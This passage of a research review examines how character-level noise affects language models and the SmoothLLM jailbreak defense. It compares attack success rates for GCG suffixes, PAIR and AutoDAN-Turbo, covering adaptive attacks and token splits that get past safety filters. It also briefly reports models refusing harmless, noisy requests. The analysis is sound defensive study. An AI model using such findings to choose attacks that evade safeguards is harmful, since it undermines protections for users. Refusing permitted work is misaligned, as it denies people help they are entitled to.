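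A failed reconstruction can also change the meaning. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet" as continuations, as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

### Do models need the recovered words?

A model could form a representation of the recovered word without using it. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether three models use it by giving them multiple-choice questions in which every character was a separate token. The researchers removed the part representing the recovered word from the vectors at that word's characters. Accuracy fell substantially when the removal started in the early layers, but hardly at all when it started in the late layers. Blocking attention between a word's characters in the early layers also reduced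 word recovery and accuracy.

Models differ greatly in how well they handle single characters. On a set of easy science questions, Qwen2.5 7B lost 2.3 points of accuracy, Gemma 2 9B lost 3.5, Llama 3.2 3B lost 35.8 and Mistral 7B lost 58.4. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports similarly large differences between models of about the same size. On the same kind of questions, Qwen2.5 7B lost 3.6 points, Llama 3.1 8B lost 21.5 and OLMo 2 7B lost 49.

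The share of words a model recovers does not explain these differences. Yang and colleagues detected 70 percent of the words inside Llama but only 54 percent inside Qwen, even though Qwen was far more accurate. Within a model family, however, larger models recovered more words in their early layers and lost less accuracy.

Models acquire this tolerance even though the tokenizer normally splits a given text in only one way during training. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) followed OLMo 2 7B through training, comparing its internal state after a normal prompt with its state after the same prompt split differently or with typos added. In both cases the difference shrank as training went on, except in the final layer, where it grew.

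A model can recover the meaning of a corrupted text and still respond differently than it would to the clean version. Jain and colleagues cite work by Geh and others in which unusual splits preserved the meaning of a text well enough to bypass safety filters. This fits the suspicion that Phi-4 complied with more jailbreaks under SmoothLLM because the noisy requests were still clear enough to answer but no longer resembled the ones it had learned to refuse.

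### Are there neurons for typos?

Tsuji and colleagues searched ten models for neurons that respond specifically to typos. The models had to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". The researchers kept only the definitions that each model answered correctly without typos, then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important word of each definition. Because a typo can also change how a word is split into tokens, they separated the two effects by testing correctly spelled words cut into the same number of tokens.

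In the Gemma 2 models, they then switched off the 0.5 percent of neurons that responded most strongly to typos:

| Model | Clean, all neurons | Clean, "typo neurons" off | One typo, all neurons | One typo, "typo neurons" off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 84% | 86% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 93% | 93% | 90% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 96% | 95% | 91% |

Switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect, so the selected neurons matter. But switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy on clean definitions at least as much as on misspelled ones. These neurons seem to process words in general, and typos make that processing more demanding. Tsuji and colleagues also note that their method cannot separate neurons that repair a typo from neurons that the typo disrupts.

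### How much does context help?

Studies of scrambled words disagree about the role of context, largely because they test different words. *Word Form Matters* (Wang et al., 2025) scrambled the inner letters of words in Wikipedia passages ("relationship" became `relatinioshp`, for example) and measured how closely the scrambled word's vector matched the original's in three Llama models. The match was nearly perfect by the last layer when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled, but the similarity reached only about 0.5 when all of them were.

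Replacing the other words in the sentence with underscores made almost no difference. Certain attention heads (separate units within the attention step) focused on the pieces of the scrambled word with or without context. Wang and colleagues conclude that models rely mainly on a word's letters, whereas people adjust how much they rely on context.

However, every scrambled word in the study had at least ten letters. Few words that long are anagrams of another word, so the letters alone are usually enough to identify the word. The result does not show how models handle pairs like "trial" and "trail", which can be told apart only from context when scrambled.

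Sperduti and Moreo studied those pairs. Words that differ from another word only in the order of their inner letters are a tiny share of the vocabulary of the British National Corpus, but they include very common ones such as "from". The 1,372 words occur an average of 1,828 times each, for a total of about 2.5 million occurrences in a corpus of roughly 100 million words, or about one word in 40. If the first and last letters can move too, "who" becomes indistinguishable from "how", and such words make up more than a third of all the words in the text.

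Even under this looser rule, BERT used the rest of the sentence to choose the right word 97 percent of the time. It was almost perfect for "form" and "from", which have very different grammatical roles. For "spectre", which has the same letters as "sceptre", it was right only 39 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. In "could you give me your number there?", it ranked "three" above "there". Both words make sense in that sentence, so the mistake would be hard for anyone to notice.

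Sperduti and Moreo also trained three small versions of BERT from scratch on Wikipedia. The first learned from normal text. The second learned from text in which the inner letters of each longer word were sorted alphabetically, so that "because" became `bacesue`. The third learned from text in which all the letters of those words were sorted. The models' average scores on a standard set of language tasks were 0.712, 0.675 and 0.694, respectively.

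With four times as much training, the second model reached 0.709, while the third did not improve. The first model had no extra training, so the second may not really have caught up. All three did poorly at judging whether sentences were grammatical, and the two trained on rearranged letters did worst.

This experiment shows that a model can learn a language without information about the order of the letters in its words. It provides little evidence about how an ordinary model copes with typos. The word "because" became `bacesue` every time, and the second model had a single token for it, so the model could learn it as just another spelling, whereas random noise damages the same word differently each time.

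### Invisible characters between the letters

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, tested much heavier noise than ordinary typos. To stop people from cheating in online exams by pasting questions into a language model, they inserted one, two or three invisible characters after every character in the question, including spaces and punctuation. They chose these at random from 256 Unicode variation selectors, which normally control how the preceding character looks. The question looks unchanged on screen, but copying it also copies the invisible characters. With one insertion per character, "the" becomes six tokens.

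The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, the set of grade-school arithmetic problems. In thinking mode, a model writes out extended reasoning before it answers.

| Model | Clean | One insertion | Two insertions | Three insertions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3% | 82.2% | 61.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 96.4% | 79.8% | 52.2% | 36.6% |
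| Qwen3-235B, not thinking | 94.8% | 66.3% | 34.3% | 19.9% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, not thinking | 94.1% | 43.4% | 4.7% | 2.6% |

On 100 harder problems from a Chinese programming contest site, DeepSeek-Reasoner's score fell from 60.8 to 40.8 with three insertions, and Qwen3-30B's score in thinking mode fell from 53.2 to 0.8.

The insertions force the tokenizer to split every word into single characters and also add meaningless tokens between those characters. Zhuo and colleagues measured the effect of splitting alone by making every character its own token without adding anything. Accuracy fell only from 95.6 to 93.0 percent for Qwen3-32B and from 93.6 to 88.3 percent for Llama 3.1 70B. Very small models lost much more accuracy, with Qwen3-0.6B falling from 58.9 to 24.0 percent.

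For larger models, the added tokens cause most of the loss in accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B solved 88.3 percent of the problems with single characters, but only 10 percent when an invisible character followed each one.

Several properties of the noise affect how much harm it does:

- **Variety.** With three insertions per character, Qwen3-30B solved 67.1 percent of the problems if the inserted character was always the same, but only about 2 percent if it came from the full set of 256.
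- **Regularity.** Random numbers of insertions between zero and two, or one on average, lowered accuracy without thinking to 25.8 percent. With exactly one insertion each time, it was 43.4 percent.
- **Merging with the text.** Adding a visible "A" after every character reduced Qwen3-30B's accuracy to 3.2 percent, which was worse than adding two. The tokenizer often joined a single "A" to the letter beside it, creating misleading tokens. When the researchers forced every character to be a separate token, this anomaly disappeared.
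- **Length.** An irrelevant introduction did not reduce accuracy on clean problems. With one insertion per character, the longest introduction lowered accuracy in thinking mode from 57.5 to 22.3 percent.

SmoothLLM's insertions are varied, irregular and visible, and they can merge with neighboring letters. In these respects they are more harmful than the invisible characters that Zhuo and colleagues inserted, but they are also much less frequent, at one per ten characters when q = 10 percent. The lightest noise that Zhuo and colleagues tried added an invisible character after about half of the visible ones, and Qwen3-30B in thinking mode still solved 75.6 percent of the problems. Their experiments keep every original character in order, so they do not show what happens when substitutions remove letters.

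### Explicit rewriting or implicit denoising?

Zhuo and colleagues considered two explanations for how models handle the insertions. One is explicit rewriting, in which the model writes a clean copy of the problem and then solves that. The other is implicit denoising, in which the layers gradually give more weight to the real characters and recover the meaning before the model writes anything.

To test the first explanation, they sorted Qwen3-30B's answers by whether each one contained a clean copy of the problem. The model was not in thinking mode, and there was one insertion per character. Each cell shows the share of answers of that type, with their accuracy in brackets.

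| Prompt | Correct copy | Faulty copy | No copy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 22.4% (93%) | 44.9% (28%) | 32.7% (33%) | 43.4% |
| Instruction to remove the noise first | 82.2% (76%) | 17.2% (28%) | 0.5% (0%) | 66.0% |
| One worked example | 87.5% (85%) | 12.4% (40%) | 0.1% (0%) | 78.8% |

Zhuo and colleagues combine correct and faulty copies and report that about half of the answers that included some rewriting were right, compared with a third of those that didn't. The entire advantage comes from correct copies. Without help, the model did slightly worse after a faulty copy than when it made no copy.

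This correlation alone is weak evidence, because problems that are easy to copy may also be easy to solve. But an instruction encouraging rewriting raised accuracy, from 57.5 to 72.8 percent in thinking mode, which suggests that rewriting helps. However, the instruction also told the model that the text contained meaningless characters, and this information may have helped by itself.

Llama 3.1 70B almost never rewrote the problem on its own. The instruction raised its accuracy only from 10.0 to 16.2 percent, while a worked example raised it to 50.8 percent. The instruction helped less when the noise was heavier. With three insertions per character, it raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy in thinking mode only from 2.2 to 3.0 percent.

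Rewriting cannot be the whole explanation, because a model has to recover the words before it can write them down. Zhuo and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that it recovers them by a simple rule, such as skipping every second token and copying the rest. First, the model wrote "the" as one normal token instead of copying "t", "h" and "e" separately, even after a worked example that spelled out the clean text character by character. Second, accuracy fell as the text became longer, whereas a fixed rule should work as well at the end of a long text as at the beginning.

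Neither observation is conclusive. A model might use a rule internally to skip the noise and then write the result in normal tokens, or it might apply the rule less reliably over long stretches. The internal evidence is also limited. In most layers, the model's representations of clean and noisy problems had a similarity above 0.6, and some attention heads concentrated on the visible characters, but the researchers did not switch off those heads to test whether the model needed them.

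The two explanations are compatible. Implicit recovery gives the model an imperfect reading. If the model then writes out the text correctly, it can reason from the clean copy. A model that answers immediately has to rely on implicit recovery alone.

### When people can read a text and models cannot

Human legibility is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to understand a text. Invisible characters make no difference to someone reading the screen, yet they reduced one model's accuracy from 95.6 to 2.2 percent. Conversely, Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sentence with the letters within its words completely shuffled, beginning `oJn amRh wno het 2023 Meatsrs`, and it restored the original, "Jon Rahm won the 2023 Masters". A person would have to solve much of the sentence as a series of anagrams.

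Character-level noise causes different problems for people and models because they receive different inputs. A reader can read the 4 in `M4T3R14L` as an "A" because the two look alike. A text model doesn't receive shapes, so it can connect them only if it has learned from its training data that people use one for the other. But the model receives every token exactly, including tokens for invisible characters.

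The comparison also depends on the model. DeepSeek-Reasoner solved 70.6 percent of the problems when three invisible characters followed each visible one, while Qwen3-30B solved almost none. In Cao and colleagues' tests, most models did much worse when the first and last letters moved too, but GPT-4 did not.

Robey and colleagues advise keeping SmoothLLM's noise low enough that a prompt keeps its meaning. To check this, the developer of a defense would need to test the model that answers the prompts, using the same kind of noise and prompts of realistic length, rather than just read a few noisy prompts.

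People and models are more alike when noise produces another valid word. If "name" becomes "game" in the question about the cat, the model receives the same tokens as it would from someone who wanted a game. Like a human reader, it gets no sign that the word was corrupted.

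## Why does noise stop some attacks and not others?

Character-level noise stops most machine-optimized suffixes because they work only when reproduced almost exactly. Attacks in ordinary language tolerate noise much better, for the same reason that harmless requests do.

### Results against optimized suffixes

In 2023 and 2024, Robey and colleagues tested models that are now old. Suffixes from the GCG attack succeeded on 98 percent of harmful requests to Vicuna, an early open chat model, and on about half of those to Llama 2. With substitution noise and more than six copies of each prompt, SmoothLLM reduced both rates to under 1 percent.

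Even two copies made a large difference. Because ties go to the defense, the attack has to succeed on both. These are the attack success rates with two copies and q = 10 percent:

| Model | Undefended | Insertion | Substitution | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 98.0% | 19.1% | 13.9% | 39.8% |
| Llama 2 | 52.0% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 11.0% |

Patches do worst partly because they can miss the suffix. In an average Llama 2 attack prompt, a 16-character patch falls entirely within the request about 37 percent of the time. Substitution spreads its 16 changes over the whole prompt, so it almost always alters the suffix.

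Suffixes made for Vicuna also worked on some commercial models of the time. They succeeded on 28.7 percent of requests to GPT-3.5 and 24.9 percent of requests to Google's PaLM 2, but only 5.6 percent for GPT-4 and less than 2 percent for two versions of Claude. SmoothLLM reduced all of these success rates to below 1 percent.

Some of these figures make the defense look better than it is. For the commercial models, Robey and colleagues tried many combinations of q and N and reported the best one for each model. Their 520 harmful requests were also repetitive, and 24 were for almost the same thing. The choice of judge is less of a concern, because the keyword judge they used for GCG can miscount replies to unintelligible prompts as jailbreaks, which makes the defense look worse. The success rates of two other suffix attacks, which GPT-4 judged, also fell to near zero.

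The paper is less clear about how much noise a single suffix can withstand. Its text says that insertions and patches at q = 10 percent push attack success below 1 percent, but a figure caption attributes that result to substitution. If either statement describes single copies, it conflicts with the two-copy results, because an attack that succeeds on both copies 13.9 percent of the time must succeed on one copy at least that often. The appendix says the experiment used between 2 and 10 copies, so the figure may show attack success after a vote.

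### Why a few changes are enough

GCG tunes its suffix without checking whether similar strings would also work, so the attack depends on an almost exact sequence of tokens. If noise changes a character, the rest of the gibberish doesn't indicate what the original was. Ordinary English is redundant enough that a model can usually work out that "goKd" means "good".

Kumarappan and Mehrotra measured how quickly suffixes fail as more of their characters change. For substitution on Llama 2, they fitted this curve:

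success rate ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

The curve gives a success rate of 21 percent after one changed character (k = 1), 6 percent after five and 2 percent after ten. At q = 10 percent, substitution changes about nine characters in an average Llama 2 suffix.

One possible explanation for the shape of the curve is that a suffix depends on a few critical characters. If each change has a probability p of hitting one, the attack survives k changes with probability (1 − p)^k. The fitted curve implies that p is about 31 percent. On this account, even an optimized suffix survives most single changes, because they miss the characters it depends on.

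Even patches that hit the suffix are less effective than substitutions. The fitted curve for patches gives an attack success rate of 14 percent after five character changes and 10 percent after ten. Neighboring characters often belong to the same token, so a patch probably damages fewer tokens than the same number of scattered changes.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra also tested attacks in ordinary language, whose success rate fell more slowly than that of suffix attacks and leveled off higher. They attribute this to ordinary-language attacks relying on the meaning of the text rather than on an exact string. They tested only two models, each with 7 billion parameters. They also do not specify which characters they changed in the ordinary-language prompts, which had no separate suffix.

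### Attacks in ordinary language

PAIR, short for Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, is an attack in which a second language model writes persuasive versions of a harmful request. The result is fluent text. Robey and colleagues compared it with GCG on a common set of requests, using ten copies and q = 5 percent:

| Model | PAIR, undefended | PAIR, SmoothLLM | GCG, undefended | GCG, SmoothLLM |
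|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 82% | 47% | 58% | 1% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 12% | 34% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 50% | 25% | 1% | 0% |
| Average | 53% | 21.25% | 23.75% | 0.75% |

SmoothLLM cut GCG's average success rate by 97 percent but PAIR's by only 60 percent. Much of the reduction for PAIR came from GPT-3.5. Without that model, PAIR's average fell from 45 to 24 percent, a little under half. Elsewhere the paper reports a 29-fold reduction for PAIR on GPT-3.5, compared with about sixfold in these results. Choosing the best settings for each model may explain the difference.

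Two simpler defenses help show what kind of text PAIR produces. Removing every word that is not in a dictionary cut GCG's average success to 3.75 percent but did not change PAIR's results on any model. A perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model rates as very improbable, cut GCG's average to 0.5 percent but PAIR's only to 35.75 percent, and almost all of PAIR's reduction came from GPT-3.5.

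SmoothLLM did better against PAIR than either of these defenses, even though PAIR's prompts contain no gibberish for the noise to disrupt. This complicates Pratap and colleagues' view that a few wrong characters leave a role-play attack intact. The prompts may well have kept their meaning, but something still made the attack succeed less often.

The kind of noise also matters. Lin and colleagues found that character changes worked better against GCG, while word changes worked better against PAIR. A reader can often restore a misspelled word from its remaining letters, but has to infer a deleted or replaced word from context alone.

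### Did the models refuse or fail to understand?

Noise may have lowered PAIR's success rate by disrupting the persuasive framing, so that the models recognized the harmful requests and refused them. But the models may also have failed to interpret the prompts, or misinterpreted them as harmless questions and answered those. The lower success rate therefore does not prove that the models recognized more of the harmful requests.

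Voting could reduce the attack success rate even without noise. Models often give different replies to the same prompt, and an attack that works on 40 percent of attempts would succeed on a majority of ten unaltered copies only 17 percent of the time. Robey and colleagues tested no noise level below 2 percent, so their results do not separate the effect of voting from that of noise.

Attack success rates can't show which of these explanations is right. In their main PAIR experiments, Robey and colleagues judged replies with Llama Guard, which checks whether a reply is harmful. Llama Guard can label a refusal, a confused answer and a request for clarification all as harmless.

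*SORRY-Bench* (2024) tests how models respond to 440 unsafe requests. When the requests were encoded, for example in Morse code, seven of eight models complied less often with every encoding. Most could not decode the text and often replied with nonsense, which the benchmark counts as refusal. That is reasonable for measuring harm, but it makes a model that cannot read a request look as safe as one that understands it and declines.

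The same benchmark measured how well automatic judges agreed with human labels, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect agreement). Keyword matching scored 37 and Llama Guard 2 scored 39, while a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human labels scored 81. Better judges exist, but they would also need a separate label for misunderstanding.

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, do not count a missing answer as a successful refusal. They recommend reporting how often a model gives a final answer alongside how often its answers are unsafe. A similar approach to noisy prompts would need several kinds of data:

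- **Separate labels.** People or a reliable judge would sort replies into refusals, harmful answers, misreadings and statements that the prompt made no sense.
- **Restatements.** In a separate run, the model would write out what it took each noisy prompt to ask, without answering it.
- **Matched harmless requests.** Researchers would add the same noise to harmless prompts of similar length and style. If the model answered these correctly but declined the harmful ones, it probably understood both.
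- **Unaltered copies.** A vote over copies without noise would measure the effect of voting alone.

At q = 5 percent, most words stay intact, so a person could read most of the PAIR prompts. But Vicuna and Llama 2 also lost accuracy on harmless questions at this noise level, so the drop in attack success could still be partly due to the models misunderstanding the prompts.

### How typos affect refusals

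Ordinary typing errors can change whether a model refuses. Zinjad, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2026), in *Can Typos Cause Harm?*, added realistic typos and paraphrases to harmful requests and tested several open models. The changes made the models' safety behavior less stable, turning some refusals into unsafe replies and some unsafe replies into refusals.

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) checked separately whether a model still understood a request and whether it still responded the same way. They gave three small open models 50 harmless and 50 harmful prompts, each in a clean version and two misspelled ones. The light version had three or four character edits on average, and the heavy version had a typo in every second word. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the replies to the clean and misspelled prompts. The table averages the results over the three models.

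| Prompts | Typos | Same understanding | Same response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Light | 100% | 90% |
| Harmful | Light | 97% | 85% |
| Harmless | Heavy | 89% | 64% |
| Harmful | Heavy | 92% | 67% |

With heavy typos, the models still understood about nine in ten prompts but gave substantively the same response to only about two in three. But the judge had to infer understanding from the replies, and a short refusal reveals little about how the model read the prompt.

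Most of the changed responses were unrelated to refusal, since responses to harmless prompts changed about as often. The decision to refuse or comply changed in 27 of the 294 pairs of replies to harmful prompts, with 12 changing toward refusal and 15 toward compliance. Misspelling requests in *SORRY-Bench* also changed compliance in both directions, by −2 to +12 percentage points depending on the model.

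There is less direct evidence about how often noise makes models refuse harmless requests. Lin and colleagues suspect that SmoothLLM causes such refusals, but they measured only whether replies followed instructions, so a refusal and a careless answer both count as failures. David and colleagues did not report refusals of harmless prompts separately. The clearest case is still Claude 4.6 Opus refusing heavily rearranged mathematics problems.

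### What a vote does with unstable refusals

Taking a majority vote across noisy copies of a prompt makes the model's more common response even more likely to decide the outcome. Suppose each of ten noisy copies of an attack prompt has the same independent chance of getting a harmful reply. The attack succeeds if at least six replies are harmful.

| Chance that one copy gets a harmful reply | Chance that the attack wins the vote |
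|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% |
| 30% | 5% |
| 50% | 38% |
| 70% | 85% |
| 80% | 97% |

Taking a majority vote over noisy copies works well against suffixes. If noise reduces a suffix's success rate to 10 percent per copy, the vote reduces it to almost zero. But if a fluent attack still works on 70 percent of noisy copies, adding copies makes the defense worse, because the attack succeeds 85 percent of the time with ten copies and 95 percent with 20.

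By the same arithmetic, Vicuna's 47 percent success rate under PAIR may combine prompts that would succeed in almost every vote with prompts that would succeed in almost none. It need not mean that every prompt had nearly even odds. Researchers would have to repeat the vote many times for each prompt to find out.

For harmless requests, the effect of unstable refusals depends on the judge. Suppose a model refuses 20 percent of the noisy copies of a harmless question. A keyword judge labels every normal answer "jailbreak", so the vote is between answering and refusing. With ten copies, refusal wins or ties only 3 percent of the time, so the user usually gets an answer.

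An accurate harm classifier labels both the answers and the refusals "not a jailbreak". SmoothLLM then picks one of all ten replies at random, so the user gets a refusal 20 percent of the time. A classifier that recognizes harm more accurately can therefore lead to more unnecessary refusals.

### What if attackers know about the defense?

An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a particular defense. It is a stricter test than reusing prompts made for an undefended model, because a real attacker may know which defense is in place.

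GCG cannot target SmoothLLM directly because it relies on gradients, which indicate how changes to the input would affect the output. SmoothLLM's random sampling and voting do not provide them. Robey and colleagues therefore built a stand-in that randomized tokens instead of characters, optimized suffixes against it, and tried them on the real defense. These suffixes were no more successful than ordinary GCG suffixes.

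That is only modest evidence of robustness, because the stand-in differs from SmoothLLM in two important ways. It replaces tokens, so unlike SmoothLLM's character changes, it cannot alter how many tokens a word contains. It also added noise only to the suffix, while SmoothLLM alters the whole prompt. The suffixes may have failed because they were made for the wrong kind of noise. The test also provides little evidence about attacks that need no gradients, such as PAIR, which uses only the model's replies.

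Lin and colleagues ran PAIR directly against defended models in 2026. They also tested AutoDAN-Turbo, another ordinary-language attack, which combines different persuasion strategies. In each cell with an arrow, the first figure is the attack's success rate without a defense and the second is its rate with SmoothLLM.

| Model | GCG suffixes | PAIR | Adaptive PAIR, SmoothLLM | AutoDAN-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
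| Vicuna 7B | 95.2% → 8.6% | 98% → 52% | 60% | 80% → 52% |
| Llama 2 7B | 49.4% → 0.8% | 12% → 6% | 8% | 31% → 24% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.4% → 12.0% | 32% → 24% | 28% | 60% → 53% |
| GPT-3.5 | Not tested | 56% → 34% | 40% | 64% → 56% |

Adapting PAIR to SmoothLLM raised PAIR's success rate by 2 to 8 percentage points on all four models, but the rate remained lower than without the defense. The individual increases are uncertain, since all the PAIR percentages are even numbers, which suggests only 50 requests were tested. The 2-point increase on Llama 2 is probably a single request.

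SmoothLLM reduced AutoDAN-Turbo's average success rate only from 59 to 46 percent, even though the prompts came from attacks on undefended models and weren't adapted to SmoothLLM. Lin and colleagues were promoting a competing defense and had little reason to find the best settings for SmoothLLM, but their results agree with earlier findings that fluent attacks survive noise better than less fluent ones on Vicuna and Llama 2.

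Noise stopped fewer suffix attacks than usual on Qwen2.5. GCG succeeded on only 19.4 percent of requests without a defense, and SmoothLLM removed little more than a third of those successes. Lin and colleagues do not explain why. If they used a keyword judge, some of the remaining replies it counted as jailbreaks may have been harmless responses to garbled prompts. The best version of their own defense, which repairs the noisy text before the model answers, reduced the success rate to 1 percent. Cleaner text may have led to refusals that the judge could recognize, but the repair step can also rewrite or remove what is left of the suffix.

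## What does noise cost on harmless requests?

SmoothLLM makes models less accurate on harmless tasks, even when it changes only a few percent of the characters. How serious the loss looks depends on whether the test allows for lucky guesses. The scores measure performance on harmless requests, so they directly test whether those requests keep their meaning under noise. They don't show whether a model lost the meaning of a question or answered a different one, since both usually lead to a wrong answer.

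### Multiple-choice tests

Robey and colleagues ran SmoothLLM on three sets of questions. In PIQA, the model chooses the better of two ways to do an everyday task. OpenBookQA consists of elementary science questions with four options. In ToxiGen, the model decides whether a statement about a group of people is toxic. These are the percentages of correct answers, with 20 copies of each prompt in the defended tests:

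| Test | Model | Guessing | Undefended | Substitution, q = 2% | Substitution, q = 5% | Patch, q = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | Llama 2 | 50 | 76.7 | 69.2 | 64.3 | 70.3 |
| PIQA | Vicuna | 50 | 77.4 | 70.7 | 66.1 | 71.9 |
| OpenBookQA | Llama 2 | 25 | 33.8 | 32.2 | 24.8 | 25.6 |
| OpenBookQA | Vicuna | 25 | 33.1 | 30.6 | 23.2 | 25.8 |
| ToxiGen | Llama 2 | 50 | 51.6 | 49.9 | 46.5 | 49.3 |
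| ToxiGen | Vicuna | 50 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 48.8 | 49.4 |

Patches lower PIQA accuracy about half as much as substitutions do, probably because they leave most words intact. Patches also stop fewer attacks, for much the same reason.

A drop from 76.7 to 64.3 percent may look moderate, but a model that knew nothing would still score 50. Suppose a model knows the answers to some questions and guesses the rest. The share it knows is then:

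share known = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

By this formula, the share of PIQA questions that Llama 2 answered correctly without guessing fell from 53 percent without SmoothLLM to 29 percent with substitution at q = 5 percent. Vicuna's share fell from 55 to 32 percent. The formula is only a rough guide because real models also have partial knowledge, but it shows that the noise removed more than 40 percent of each model's advantage over guessing.

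On OpenBookQA, the same noise left both models scoring no better than chance. Their clean scores were already low, about what someone would get by knowing one answer in nine and guessing the rest. Robey and colleagues describe the clean and defended scores on OpenBookQA and ToxiGen as "particularly close", which is because the undefended models had so little accuracy to lose. On ToxiGen, both models scored near chance even without noise, so the results show almost nothing about how much noise reduces accuracy.

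Robey and colleagues describe the effect of noise on harmless requests differently across their paper. In an appendix they find no "significant trade-offs", but in the main text they call the trade-off "modest, yet non-negligible" and consider it manageable when q is 5 percent or less. In the journal abstract they still call it "small, though non-negligible".

Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) are much more critical in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*. They write that character changes can alter a prompt so much that defended models "can no longer understand nominal queries" (ordinary, harmless ones). Their team included all four SmoothLLM researchers. They were introducing a replacement for character noise, so they had a reason to stress its faults, but the OpenBookQA scores support their criticism.

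Whether the protection justifies the lost accuracy depends on how vulnerable the model is. In the comparison of PAIR and GCG at q = 5 percent, attacks on Llama 2 succeeded at most 4 percent of the time without a defense, so there were few to prevent. Yet with ten copies and substitution at that noise level, Llama 2's PIQA score fell from 76.7 to 62.1 percent. Vicuna was much more vulnerable and gained far more protection, with a slightly smaller drop in its score.

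The multiple-choice tests also stop at q = 5 percent. Many of the attack tests used 10 percent or more, and 10 percent is the default in the code that Robey and colleagues published.

### Why do more copies raise the score?

With substitution at q = 5 percent, Llama 2's PIQA score rose from 55.1 percent with two copies to 59.1 with six, 62.1 with ten and 64.3 with 20. Robey and colleagues suggest that more copies give a better estimate of the majority vote. But SmoothLLM's vote doesn't compare answers, so it isn't obvious why extra copies should make the returned reply more accurate.

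Refusals could explain part of the improvement. With two copies, a single refusal produces a tie, and the user gets the refusal. If the model refused 10 percent of noisy copies, the user would get a refusal on 19 percent of questions with two copies but only 1.6 percent with six. But this effect would be almost complete by six copies, and Llama 2's score kept rising after that.

Alternatively, the tests may have used a vote over the answers themselves. If so, SmoothLLM's users would get less accurate answers than the 20-copy scores suggest. A vote between two answers, with ties broken at random, is exactly as accurate as a single answer. A reply to one noisy copy would therefore be right only about 55 percent of the time on PIQA, where guessing scores 50. The paper does not describe how the answers were combined, and the published code runs only the attack tests.

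### Following instructions

Robey and colleagues also tested instruction-following with IFEval, which has 541 prompts. They measured prompt-level accuracy, which counts a reply only if it meets every instruction in the prompt, and instruction-level accuracy, which credits each instruction separately. With ten copies, both fell roughly in a straight line as q increased. The paper presents these results only in charts.

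*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) reports results for Vicuna at SmoothLLM's default settings of ten copies and 10 percent substitution. It also uses AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4o compares a model's replies to 805 prompts with a fixed set of replies, here from undefended Vicuna. The score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins, adjusted so that longer replies have no advantage.

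| Vicuna 13B | AlpacaEval | IFEval, prompt level |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 61.5% | 47% |
| SmoothLLM, 10% substitution | 27.8% | 24% |

SmoothLLM roughly halved both scores. Guessing has little effect on either test, so it hides little of the loss. Hase and colleagues were promoting a rival defense, which adds noise to the vectors that represent tokens instead of to characters. But they used SmoothLLM's default settings, and a large loss at 10 percent noise is consistent with the decline Robey and colleagues reported.

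Hase and colleagues also tested a hybrid that uses character noise only at the start of a reply. The model chooses each of the first 20 tokens by a vote across ten noisy copies of the prompt, then writes the rest from the clean prompt. With 6 to 8 percent noise, Vicuna scored only 29 to 32 percent on IFEval, compared with 47 percent undefended, and 42 to 48 percent on AlpacaEval. The model may have trouble recovering from a bad start, even once it has the clean prompt. Some instructions, such as a request to use only lower-case letters, also apply to the opening words.

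With only 2 percent substitution, the hybrid lowered Llama 2's scores much less. The model's AlpacaEval score fell from 51 to 50.5 percent and its IFEval score from 38.3 to 34.2 percent. This noise stopped every attack in one set of 100 prompts, which had a 69 percent success rate on the undefended model. Light noise can therefore be worth using when an attack is fragile. But on Vicuna, 73 percent of attacks of the same type still succeeded against the hybrid at 8 percent noise.

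### Knowledge, mathematics and refusals

Results for other models are less consistent. *SecurityLingua* (Li, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) measured GPT-4's average score across three multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge (ARC, GPQA and MMLU) and one arithmetic test (GSM8K). SmoothLLM reduced the average from 69.7 to 58.0 percent. It also caused about 4 percent of queries to be rejected. If that rate applies to these four tests, refusals explain at most about a third of the loss, and wrong answers explain the rest.

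The average does not show how much of the loss came from arithmetic. Accuracy could have fallen more on arithmetic than on the other tests, because undefended models lose a lot of accuracy when typos affect numbers.

In *You Can't Eat Your Cake and Have It Too*, Mai, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 2 scored 31 percent on MMLU both with and without SmoothLLM. They used ten questions from each of 57 subjects, told the models to analyze every option, and counted an answer as wrong if it was not in the required format.

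This result is weak evidence that noise is harmless, because each question has four options and Llama 2 was only six points above chance. If SmoothLLM had erased half of that advantage, the score would have fallen by three points, which random variation could hide in a test with 570 questions.

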